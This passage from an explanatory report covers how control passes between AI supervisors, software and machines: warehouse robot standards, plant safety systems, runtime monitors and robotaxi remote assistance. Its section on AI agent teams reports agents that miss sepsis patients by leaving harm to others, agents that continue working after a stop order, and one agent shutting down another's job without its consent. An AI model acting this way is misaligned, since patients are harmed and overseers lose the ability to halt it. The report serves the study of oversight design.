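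In a demonstration with 80 simulated robots, the fleet finished 32 tasks made up of 482 smaller jobs in three minutes. The software revised its plan 12 times. Each revision took 0.36 seconds on average and at most 0.87, so the operator's requests took effect quickly. The designers also compared eight other ways of planning a similar workload. One planned every known task in advance instead of a few at a time. It finished the work about as fast but sometimes needed almost seven minutes to calculate a plan, which is too long for an operator who has just changed a priority.

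The system handles one kind of conflict better than Chiou's switcher did. Late in the demonstration, the operator raised the priority of one task while reserving ten robots for another, which left too few for the first. The software reported that it could not do both and prompted the operator to choose, and the operator chose the prioritized task. The software could detect this conflict by counting robots, but it would have had more trouble detecting that it had misinterpreted what the operator wanted.

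Tasks that are already running continue when the plan changes, so robots don't leave jobs half-finished. When the operator brought one task forward, for example, a team busy with another finished that one first. But an operator who sees a team heading for an oil spill needs to stop it immediately, so a warehouse would also need a stop command that bypasses the planner.

The planning also worked in a larger test with 170 robots and 100 tasks, in which robots failed at random. The fleet completed every task, and no plan took longer than 1.65 seconds to calculate. At the higher failure rate, however, the fleet had too few robots and needed 1,120 seconds to finish tasks that had all arrived within 480.

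All of this evidence is about planning methods. The designers did not run a study with participants or compare the system with one in which the software had the final say, so it is unclear how well ordinary operators would use these powers.

### A team of AI agents and its safety lead

Every transfer of control described so far was between a human and a machine. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams made up only of AI agents, which are programs that are built on language models and can run code and edit files. A project manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coder agents. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that did the whole job, and ran the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

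One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. The other 73 would cost $500 each, bringing the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how many sepsis cases to miss to save money.

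Teams generally missed more cases than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's good behaviour when it works alone, or on one kind of job, is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave on another.

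Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders checked their own parts, but often no agent ran the finished program on real patient records. Agents that noticed missed patients sometimes left the problem alone because the faulty code belonged to another agent. In ordinary teams, an agent discovered the harm in only about 27% of runs.

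Statistically, 84% of the average sepsis gap was accounted for by whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news job, the figure was only 16%. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

The team then tried several remedies. The figures below are average gains in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

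| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead had permission to change any file in the project, so it could override the other coders' work. Its stated powers did not extend to the agents themselves, which makes this a test of correcting a subordinate rather than stopping or replacing one.

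Naming a lead worked well on the sepsis job, but its gain on the news job was too small to distinguish from zero. The document, which set out safety requirements for the whole system, brought modest gains on both. The combination was the most reliable. The effect of group chat varied widely between models. On the sepsis job, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

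Giving the lead's job to one named agent seems to have mattered at least as much as giving that agent the power to override. In another arrangement, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, anywhere in the code. Each coder then had much the same permission as the lead, but this did not close the gap on the sepsis job. The experiment did not include a lead that could only advise, which would have separated the effect of the role from the effect of the permission.

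Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help either. Coders cannot report harm that nobody has noticed, and the manager could read the files but not edit them.

The same idea had some success outside programming. The researchers added an ethics lead with explicit authority over the team in ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals then scored better on ethics than a single agent's.

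These agents controlled files, and a bad edit is easier to reverse than a collision. The finding is still relevant to the warehouse, because a supervisory AI may itself consist of several agents. If one handles traffic, another the map and a third maintenance, each could treat robot 47's stops as another agent's responsibility. The warehouse could name one agent that must investigate such cases and may take over any robot, whichever agent normally directs it.

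### Sending work back or stopping it

Managing other agents is demanding. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) reports an early test in which a manager built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 20 projects with human and AI workers. Its average score for completing the goals was 0.313, compared with 0.135 for a manager that took random actions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but giving the manager more authority can still make a team's work worse.

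In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five AI agents write business reports about laptops, using product data and customer reviews. In half of the runs, the manager agent could reject a worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report, while in the other half it could only comment. The teams wrote one report of each kind for each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

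The teams whose manager could only comment did slightly better. Their reports were clearer, scored 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the other teams, and had the higher overall score for 28 of the 43 laptops. Both kinds of team were equally accurate about technical specifications. Teams with a more powerful manager processed about 50% more text, which makes them more expensive to run, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

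The two kinds of team wrote first drafts of similar quality, so the loss seems to come from revision. However, the differences are small, and a panel of AI models scored usefulness and clarity.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can check the work, and harms it when the manager can only give feedback. This is an interpretation, because they did not vary how easily the manager could check the work, but the sepsis experiment fits it. A safety lead could run the program on records with known answers and count the missed patients, but the laptop manager had no such test for business advice. The warehouse AI can easily check whether robot 47 reached its shelf. It would find it much harder to tell whether the robot is right to be cautious about a dark patch on the floor, so overruling the robot there could do more harm than good.

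An order to revise leaves the worker in control, and many systems for supervising AI agents also leave the agent in control. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an agent's actions still match its instructions. Like Chiou's switcher, the monitor averages recent readings so that one odd step does not trigger an intervention, and it reacts most readily to destructive actions. When it intervenes, it adds a correction to the information the agent is about to read, and the agent continues working.

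Some newer experiments give agents stronger powers or test a command to stop. In one setting in *Worse Together* (2026), an agent could shut down or shrink a job another agent was running, and the researchers checked whether the other agent had agreed first. The agents were peers, so neither had a supervisor's authority over the other.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop. The order comes after the agent's first or second command in a longer job, either as a message in the conversation or within the output of the agent's own command. The agent passes only if it issues no further commands, so one that acknowledges the order and then finishes the job fails. This kind of halt depends on the subordinate's cooperation. If the warehouse AI can only ask robot 47 to stop, it has less power than an AI that can cut the current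 to the robot's motors.

Subordinates may carry on after their supervisor is stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an AI coordinator pass on any shutdown order to the agents below it. As a backup, it recommends time limits that shut down agents left without a coordinator, and caps on how many agents can run at once. These proposals come without test results, and they suit software better than machinery. A program can just end, but a robot that shuts down halfway across an aisle becomes an obstacle, and one carrying a heavy load up a ramp may need to reach level ground before it shuts down.

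## Who may take over in factories, warehouses and process plants

Industrial sites needed rules about who may stop, move and restart a machine long before anyone proposed an AI supervisor. Those rules appear in standards, specifications and companies' accounts of their own systems. These documents show what their writers require or intend, but not how often people follow the rules or how many accidents the rules prevent.

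### Seven modes for a warehouse robot

The German car industry's association, VDA, sets out VDA 5050 in *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). This common language lets one fleet controller direct robots from different manufacturers. The controller sends each robot an order containing a route and jobs to do along the way, and the robot carries it out and reports back. When VDA (2026) released the latest version in April, it said that the interface now takes account of robots that plan their own paths. VDA 5050 does not cover how the controller makes traffic decisions, so the controller could be an AI or a simple program.

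Each robot reports that it is in one of seven modes:

| Mode | Who commands the robot | What the fleet controller may send | What happens to the current order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fleet controller | Orders and immediate commands | Continues |
| Semi-automatic | Fleet controller, but a person sets the speed | Orders and immediate commands | Continues |
| Intervened | A person at the robot's controls | Orders for later, or a cancellation | Robot keeps it |
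| Manual | A person at the robot's controls | Nothing | Robot clears it |
| Startup | Nobody yet | Nothing | Robot clears it |
| Service | Authorised staff, who may reconfigure the robot | Nothing | Robot clears it |
| Teach-in | A person teaching the robot, for example a new map | Nothing | Robot clears it |

In most of the takeovers in this table, a person takes control from a machine. Intervened mode suits a short rescue, in which an operator steers robot 47 around a fallen box and the robot then resumes its order. If the robot finds it cannot continue the order, it switches itself to manual mode. If someone has driven it to a place where it can't use its last known route point as a starting point, it deletes that point from its report. This partly solves the problem Kortenkamp and colleagues described, in which a robot regains control with an outdated record, but only for the robot's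 place on its route.

None of the predefined commands lets the fleet controller change a robot's mode, so a supervisory AI that used only these commands could not take robot 47 back from a person who had put it in manual mode. However, manufacturers may add their own commands. VDA also does not assign responsibility for operation, so each site must decide which people may use the robot's controls.

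The predefined commands do not let the controller turn the wheels directly either. An AI could pause robot 47, cancel its order or prescribe the exact path it must follow, but the robot's own software would still drive it. The manufacturer would have to extend the interface for the AI to bypass that software, as in the opening example.

Many robots have a physical pause button, but a site can let the fleet controller restart a robot that somebody paused by hand. An emergency stop on the robot itself is stricter, because a person has to acknowledge it at the robot. A technician about to reach under a robot should therefore not rely on the pause button.

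Under VDA 5050, a robot must ask the fleet controller for permission to enter some zones, and if no answer arrives in time, it must act as if permission had not been given. The Electric Elves assistants instead decided for themselves when their users did not answer. Waiting is usually safer, though a waiting robot can block an aisle. A robot that loses its connection continues to the last point the controller has released, so an AI that detected a spill just after the connection dropped could not stop the robot.

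VDA describes the specification as optional and warns against using it as a safety standard. People on the warehouse floor therefore need other protection, such as a robot-mounted laser scanner or bumper that works regardless of the fleet controller's orders.

### Keeping other controllers out during repairs

Robot arms in factories have a stricter rule. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot installations, has sections on local control, remote control and "single-point-of-control" (ISO, 2025). IDEC, a supplier of industrial safety equipment, lists these among the additions.

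Single point of control means that only one control station at a time can set a robot moving. Once a technician has put the robot under local control, no other source may start it or switch it out of local control.

Suppose a robot arm stops with a part jammed in its gripper, and a technician enters the cell to free it. The central scheduler registers an idle arm and a growing queue, and sends the next job. Its queue data may be correct, but it has no data showing that the technician's hand is in the gripper. With a single point of control, the arm doesn't run the job, whether or not the scheduler has detected the technician.

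According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the companion standard for the robots themselves calls for a mode selector that locks in each position, for example with a key, and allows only one mode per position. A technician who takes the key into the cell also takes the authority to restart the robot. An access code can replace the key, but somebody outside the cell may know it.

The rule also stops a central system from moving the arm even when it has a good reason to. A supervisory AI that detected a fault during the repair could warn the technician but could not move the arm out of the way. That seems justified, since a wrongly permitted movement could kill someone, while blocking one by mistake usually just loses some production time.

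A VDA 5050 robot in service mode likewise refuses any order it receives and reports an error. But this rule governs messages, and VDA says the specification is not for safety. ISO's standard would not provide the missing safety rule for robot 47, because its scope excludes the hazards of robots driving around on mobile platforms. A warehouse could still apply the principle by giving each robot a lockable switch that cuts off outside commands.

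### The controller that shuts down a plant

A refinery or chemical plant usually has two control systems. The basic process control system handles everyday work, such as keeping a tank at the right temperature. The safety instrumented system monitors for danger. Honeywell (2017) describes its parts as sensors, a logic solver that makes the decision, and final elements such as shut-off valves. If the pressure in a reactor passes a fixed limit, for example, the safety system closes the feed valve without approval from the operator or the main controller.

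Engineers call this a trip. It takes control from a machine, and often from a person too, and gives it to a much simpler machine. A trip is one of the closest working precedents for an AI that overrides subordinate machines, but the simpler machine only follows a fixed rule, putting the equipment into its fallback state and leaving it there. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*, guidance on an engineering forum, advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is a good justification. A protective interlock instead blocks a dangerous command, whether from an operator or the control system, and stops blocking when the danger has passed.

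The safety system needs to be independent because it has to work when the main controller is wrong. Suppose both systems read one temperature sensor, which sticks at 80 degrees while the tank heats to 150. The main controller keeps heating the tank because it seems too cool, and the safety system does nothing because 80 degrees is below its limit. A second sensor would have caught the error. Instrumentation Tools' guidance applies the same reasoning to shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance. A warehouse AI that relies on a single map has the same weakness.

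Plants also limit how much safety may depend on a person. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, covers alarms that require an operator to act. Under the lighter set of rules, such an alarm can count as reducing a risk by a factor of up to 10, for instance from an overflow expected every 10 years to one expected every 100. If the plant needs a larger reduction, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet stricter requirements.

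The main standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition, since replaced, ruled out artificial intelligence only when a plant wanted to accept a logic solver at the second-lowest of four safety levels because of its record in earlier use (IEC 2003). Such a device also could not reconfigure itself while running, which makes sense because a good record is weak evidence about a device that has since changed. The current edition dates from 2016, was amended in 2017, and was still on sale in February 2026 (IEC 2026).

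### How people may switch protection off

An operator generally can't block a trip as it happens, but people can disable a safety function in advance. Plants need these bypasses to test or replace a faulty sensor, or to start up equipment whose readings are outside their normal range. In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, Elliott quotes the current edition's rules. Designers must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present, and must protect them against unauthorised use, for example with keys or passwords. The plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators need training on when to use a bypass and must know how long it may last.

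A plant that bypasses a pressure trip for an hour might station a worker at a separate gauge, with a radio and access to a shut-off valve. The bypass removes the automatic system's authority, and the worker does its job until the bypass ends.

CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from an American body for chemical process safety, recommends rechecking that precautions still work during any bypass that lasts many hours. It also suggests letting software handle routine bypasses during start-up, with a timer that restores the protection. Because the timer returns to the safer setting, forgetting to act creates no new danger.

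Some plants require two actions for a bypass. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes a "Bypass Enable" key switch that must be turned before the safety system will accept a bypass request from the operator's screen. If the connection to the screen fails during a bypass, an operator can still restore the protection by turning the key back. The first edition of the IEC standard also said that bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working, so a person could still stop the plant.

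Keys have weaknesses too. Elliott complains that anybody can turn a switch and that switches leave no record. Without a record, a new shift may not know which protections are off. Elliott works in marketing at Schneider Electric and promotes its software as the alternative, but the complaint is reasonable. A log of every bypass would help with either method.

A warehouse would face the same issue if its AI could disable a robot's laser scanner because false alarms were delaying deliveries. A key switch like the one Kenexis describes would block the AI's request until a person approved it.

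### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A fixed limit on pressure or speed suits a plant that can shut a valve. It is less suitable for a moving machine, where the safe speed depends on what lies ahead. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain a design for this problem. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, it has three parts:

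1. A primary controller runs the machine. It can be a neural network or a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A backup controller is ready to take over. It does something simple, such as braking, that engineers can verify.
3. A monitor repeatedly predicts whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and switches to the backup before the answer becomes no.

The timing of a takeover depends on two sets of states. *Certified Control*, a 2021 paper on autonomous vehicles, defines the safe region as the states that avoid outcomes such as collisions, and the recovery region as the part of the safe region from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. A robot heading for a shelf at full speed and one centimetre away is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but it has left the recovery region because it cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore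 has to act while the robot is still in the recovery region.

For a robot driving straight at a shelf, the check is whether it can stop in time. A robot with speed v and braking rate a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. Suppose robot 47 is 2.5 metres from the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second, and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second per second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it is still safe.

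The monitor must also allow for what the primary controller might do before the next check. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives a rule that switches controllers when the machine could leave its safety region within the next update period. If the monitor checks ten times a second, in the worst case robot 47 accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes, travelling 2.41 metres in total. That is less than 2.5 metres, so the primary controller keeps control.

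If the robot does accelerate, it is about 2.3 metres from the shelf at the next check, and in the worst case it would need 2.64 metres to stop. The monitor switches to the backup immediately, and the robot stops 9 centimetres from the shelf. If the monitor waited for one more check while the robot kept accelerating, the robot would hit the shelf.

The calculation doesn't depend on why the primary controller is speeding towards a shelf. The design's main attraction is therefore that engineers can replace or retrain the primary controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. But the guarantee holds only if the model of the machine is accurate. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 4.4 metres to stop instead of 2.2, and it hits the shelf at about 1.5 metres per second. Engineers could set the monitor for a slippery floor everywhere, but then robots would have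 to slow down much earlier on dry floors too.

How readily the monitor should act depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which must almost never fail to detect a person in the way. False alarms matter less there because people can usually take the stairs. On fighter aircraft, where an automatic recovery system can interrupt a mission, pilots tolerate very few false alarms and can switch the system off.

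### Returning control, and limiting it without a takeover

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched design returns control to the primary controller as soon as the machine is out of danger. If that controller repeats its mistake, control may switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out parts and resembles the contest between operators and software in Chiou's robot experiment. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person inspecting the problem. For a robot that has just driven at a shelf, the latched design seems better, although it adds to the operator's queue.

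Another option is a shield, or filter, which changes only the dangerous part of a command and otherwise leaves the primary controller in charge. If the controller commands a speed of 3 metres per second where the safe limit is 2, the shield passes on a command for 2. This makes driving smoother than a full takeover would, but takes more computing.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, apply the design to controllers built on large AI models. The AI may propose sophisticated actions, but it has authority to carry them out only while the monitor finds that the conditions for safety still hold. As uncertainty rises, the system can first tighten limits, then block actions and finally switch to the backup. The paper is a research agenda and does not report results from a working plant. Zheng and colleagues also warn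 that a threshold chosen from test results is evidence, not a formal guarantee.

A Simplex design reverses the warehouse arrangement. A supervisory AI is complex and hard to verify, so it would lose control to a much simpler device. If the AI took over robot 47, its commands would have to pass through the same monitor as the robot's own.

Fleets complicate the choice of backup, because a robot that brakes can endanger the others. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) present a version of the Simplex architecture that can use a more capable backup. It checks commands during operation, so the backup does not have to be proved safe in advance. They prove that the architecture keeps the system safe and demonstrate it on coordinated groups of robots. In a second case study, it prevented collisions among simulated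 fighter aircraft even though neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### AI in charge of cooling and warehouse traffic

Google and DeepMind's system for cooling data centres was an early industrial example with several of these layers. At first, the AI only recommended settings, and staff decided whether to use them. In 2018 the companies announced that the AI was controlling the cooling equipment directly, choosing new settings every five minutes.

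The AI chose the cooling settings, but each command went through two checks. The AI's software compared it with safety limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control returned automatically to the conventional rules that had run the cooling before. Operators could also end AI control at any time.

The companies reported energy savings of about 30% after several months, but this measures efficiency and is little evidence of how well the overrides worked. In 2022 DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two other sites. Cooling is also an easier test because a building warms up over minutes, so people and backup systems have more time to react than they would with a robot two metres from a shelf.

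AI now directs warehouse traffic on a far larger scale. In July 2025 Amazon introduced DeepFleet, a model that coordinates the movements of its warehouse robots, and said it would cut their travel time by 10%. By then the company had deployed a million robots. In the announcement, Amazon discussed speed and cost but did not explain who could override the model or whether the model could take over an individual robot.

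### What machines may do alone

In most of these designs, an automatic layer may act alone to make a machine do less, for example by refusing a command, slowing a robot, closing a valve or switching to a simpler controller. People usually decide when to remove protection or put a machine back into motion after an emergency, for example by bypassing a trip, releasing an emergency stop or ending local control. The decisions are split this way because a needless restart can injure someone, while a needless stop usually wastes time.

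There are exceptions. Software may restore control to the primary controller in an unlatched design, and it may bypass a safeguard during a plant's start-up if a timer restores the safeguard. Google's AI changed the cooling settings all day without people approving each change. In each case, people set the limits beforehand, and something other than the AI enforced them.

In the warehouse, this would let the AI stop robot 47 by itself wherever stopping is safe. To drive the robot, the AI would need a separate monitor that it could not switch off. It would be unable to take the robot back from a technician who had locked it for repair.

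## Remote assistance in robotaxi fleets

A needless stop in a warehouse mostly wastes time, but a car stopped on a public road may block an ambulance, so someone has to get it moving again. Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance for this, and the car still drives itself.

A person who gives a robotaxi remote assistance may still determine what the car does next, even though they don't take it over. Nearly all the evidence is about people advising one car at a time. It applies to a supervisory AI mainly when it covers how a subordinate machine gets help and whether the machine is allowed to refuse that help.

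### How a car gets help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) is based on their answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

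According to Waymo's reply, when one of its robotaxis meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, which goes to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent answers or suggests a path, on average within "a matter of seconds", while the car continues to act on its own software. The car then follows the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one recorded case, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After responding, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

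The subordinate machine therefore starts the exchange and can veto the result. Waymo's agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble, so if the software misses a problem, no remote agent is responsible for noticing it. The warehouse AI, by contrast, monitors robot 47 whether or not the robot asks for help.

The seven companies give their remote staff somewhat different powers:

| Company | What remote staff may do | What limits them | One-way signal delay |
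|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Truck follows it only if safe | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's | Car may reject, adjust or delay it | 100–140 ms; at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, or direct it to a safe stop | Car won't proceed if it detects a danger | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Car overrides risky input | 200 ms |
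| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it a short way; as a last resort, drive it | Car must grant access; 10 mph at most | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Car may refuse | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Car won't act on unsafe guidance | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla is the exception because its staff can take control from the machine. They may do so only after other measures have failed and the car is stationary or nearly so, and the car's software must first grant access. A person therefore proposes the takeover and the machine approves it, which reverses level 5 on the ten-level scale. Requiring the software's approval protects passengers from a remote driver who might take over a moving car by mistake, but it could also keep a rescuer out if that software were faulty.

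Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

The word "advice" can understate what the other companies' staff do. According to May Mobility's letter, an agent may approve a choice outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour. Approving such a choice is closer to lifting a restriction than to offering an opinion, even though the car still steers itself.

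According to Markey's office, all seven companies gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter is less explicit than the others. It describes limits on speed and acceleration, and checks of the connection and the car's condition, but contains no direct promise that the car will reject bad advice. Tesla may have given that assurance separately, in answer to follow-up questions the senator's staff sent.

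### Staffing and delay

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, or one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include a specialist team that handles collisions and deals with the police, so fewer are available for routine questions. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

Staffing and ride figures put a loose upper limit on how much remote help Waymo's cars get. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours in that time, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If each answer took 15 seconds, agents could give at most seven per ride on average. The real number is probably much lower because agents spend some of that time waiting for requests, but the staffing figure isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

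Each delay in the table is a latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, partly because their connection is slower, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

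The extra tenth of a second probably matters little when the agent is only giving advice. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 78 metres if the agent studies the scene for five seconds. It matters more whether the car checks an old answer against its new surroundings, which Waymo says its cars do. Latency is a greater worry when a person is driving the car remotely. Even at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so Tesla's missing latency figure would be the most useful.

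Markey's office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate. The objection is reasonable where an answer depends on traffic law, though an agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer to a car in Austin.

### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

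At a regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled during the December power outage, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). In March, city officials used Waymo's own data to count almost 1,600 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco gives the exact figure as 1,593 and adds that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car.

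SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The staffing figures support his view. If all 70 agents had served only the 800 cars in the area and taken 30 seconds per answer, they would have needed almost six minutes to answer one request from every car.

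Soon after the event, Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disabled wireless links, the cars might have refused everything the agents suggested, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's later account of a backlog best fits an overloaded queue. Some cars may also have refused advice, but Waymo has not published a count of refusals.

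Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered requests could matter. If an agent clears the fifth car in a line, that car still can't move until the first one does. Software that treats each request separately can't account for this, but a supervisory AI with a view of the whole street could move the first car's request to the front of the queue.

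A more basic problem was that the cars stopped in live lanes while they waited for help. Smith argues that a car which pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe fallback state. On the industry's scale of driving automation, Smith would arguably put such a car at level 3, which relies on a person as backup, instead of level 4, which does not. An unanswered request would have done much less harm if the car had been able to pull over first.

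Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars more discretion. It began sending them data on regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". By March, Wang reports, the company could notify the whole fleet of an outage, after which cars at dark signals would no longer need to contact its remote agents. It changed the rule in advance so that fewer decisions would reach the agents during a crisis.

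The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually handle a dark signal, but they are weaker evidence that the cars can do so without help, because some of the crossings presumably followed an agent's answer. If agents almost always confirmed the car's plan, the new rule changes very little. If they told the car to wait at one crossing in 50, then on a similar day under the new rule, the cars would make about 140 crossings that a person would have delayed.

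An operator can also reduce the number of questions by running fewer cars. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Waymo kept its service running at first because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It later paused service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since added a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

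More agents would not help in every mass stoppage. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Separate faults are unlikely to stop so many cars at once, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as software, a server or a network link. Whatever the cause, their fallback state left them in the road.

The remedy depends on which shared part fails. A car that has lost only its connection may still be able to steer to the kerb, as Waymo says its cars can. A car whose driving software has crashed may only be able to brake. A remote adviser is little use in either case, because advice can't reach the first car and the second can't act on it. Somebody has to go to the car, or the company needs a separate way to control it.

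### A wrong answer

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

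The car had been right to stop, so human help made the result worse. Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe suggestions, but this one did not, probably because a car needs independent evidence to refuse. If an agent suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it, the car has good grounds to refuse. But when the car requests help because its own evidence is inconclusive, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. This explanation is tentative because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

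Even a very accurate agent can leave a substantial risk. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 80%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%.

About one "No" in 13 would therefore send the car past a bus that was loading children. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the risk would fall to about one in 600. But a poor image could lead both agents to make the same mistake. Asking two agents every question would also double the workload that caused the backlog in San Francisco.

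To reduce the number of second opinions needed, the car could accept any "Yes" immediately and ask for a second opinion only before moving off after a "No". A mistaken "Yes" keeps the car waiting behind a harmless bus for a minute or so, while a mistaken "No" may send it towards a child. Factory rules are similarly stricter about restarting a machine than about stopping it.

Markey's office asks whether the agent in the Austin incident lacked an American licence or was working from outdated information because of a slow connection. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation, but a poor image, a slow connection or carelessness remains possible.

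Waymo's software had made a similar mistake before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025, but most of the incidents now under review came later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator opened that review in November 2026 to assess whether the update was adequate.

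### Trouble the car does not report

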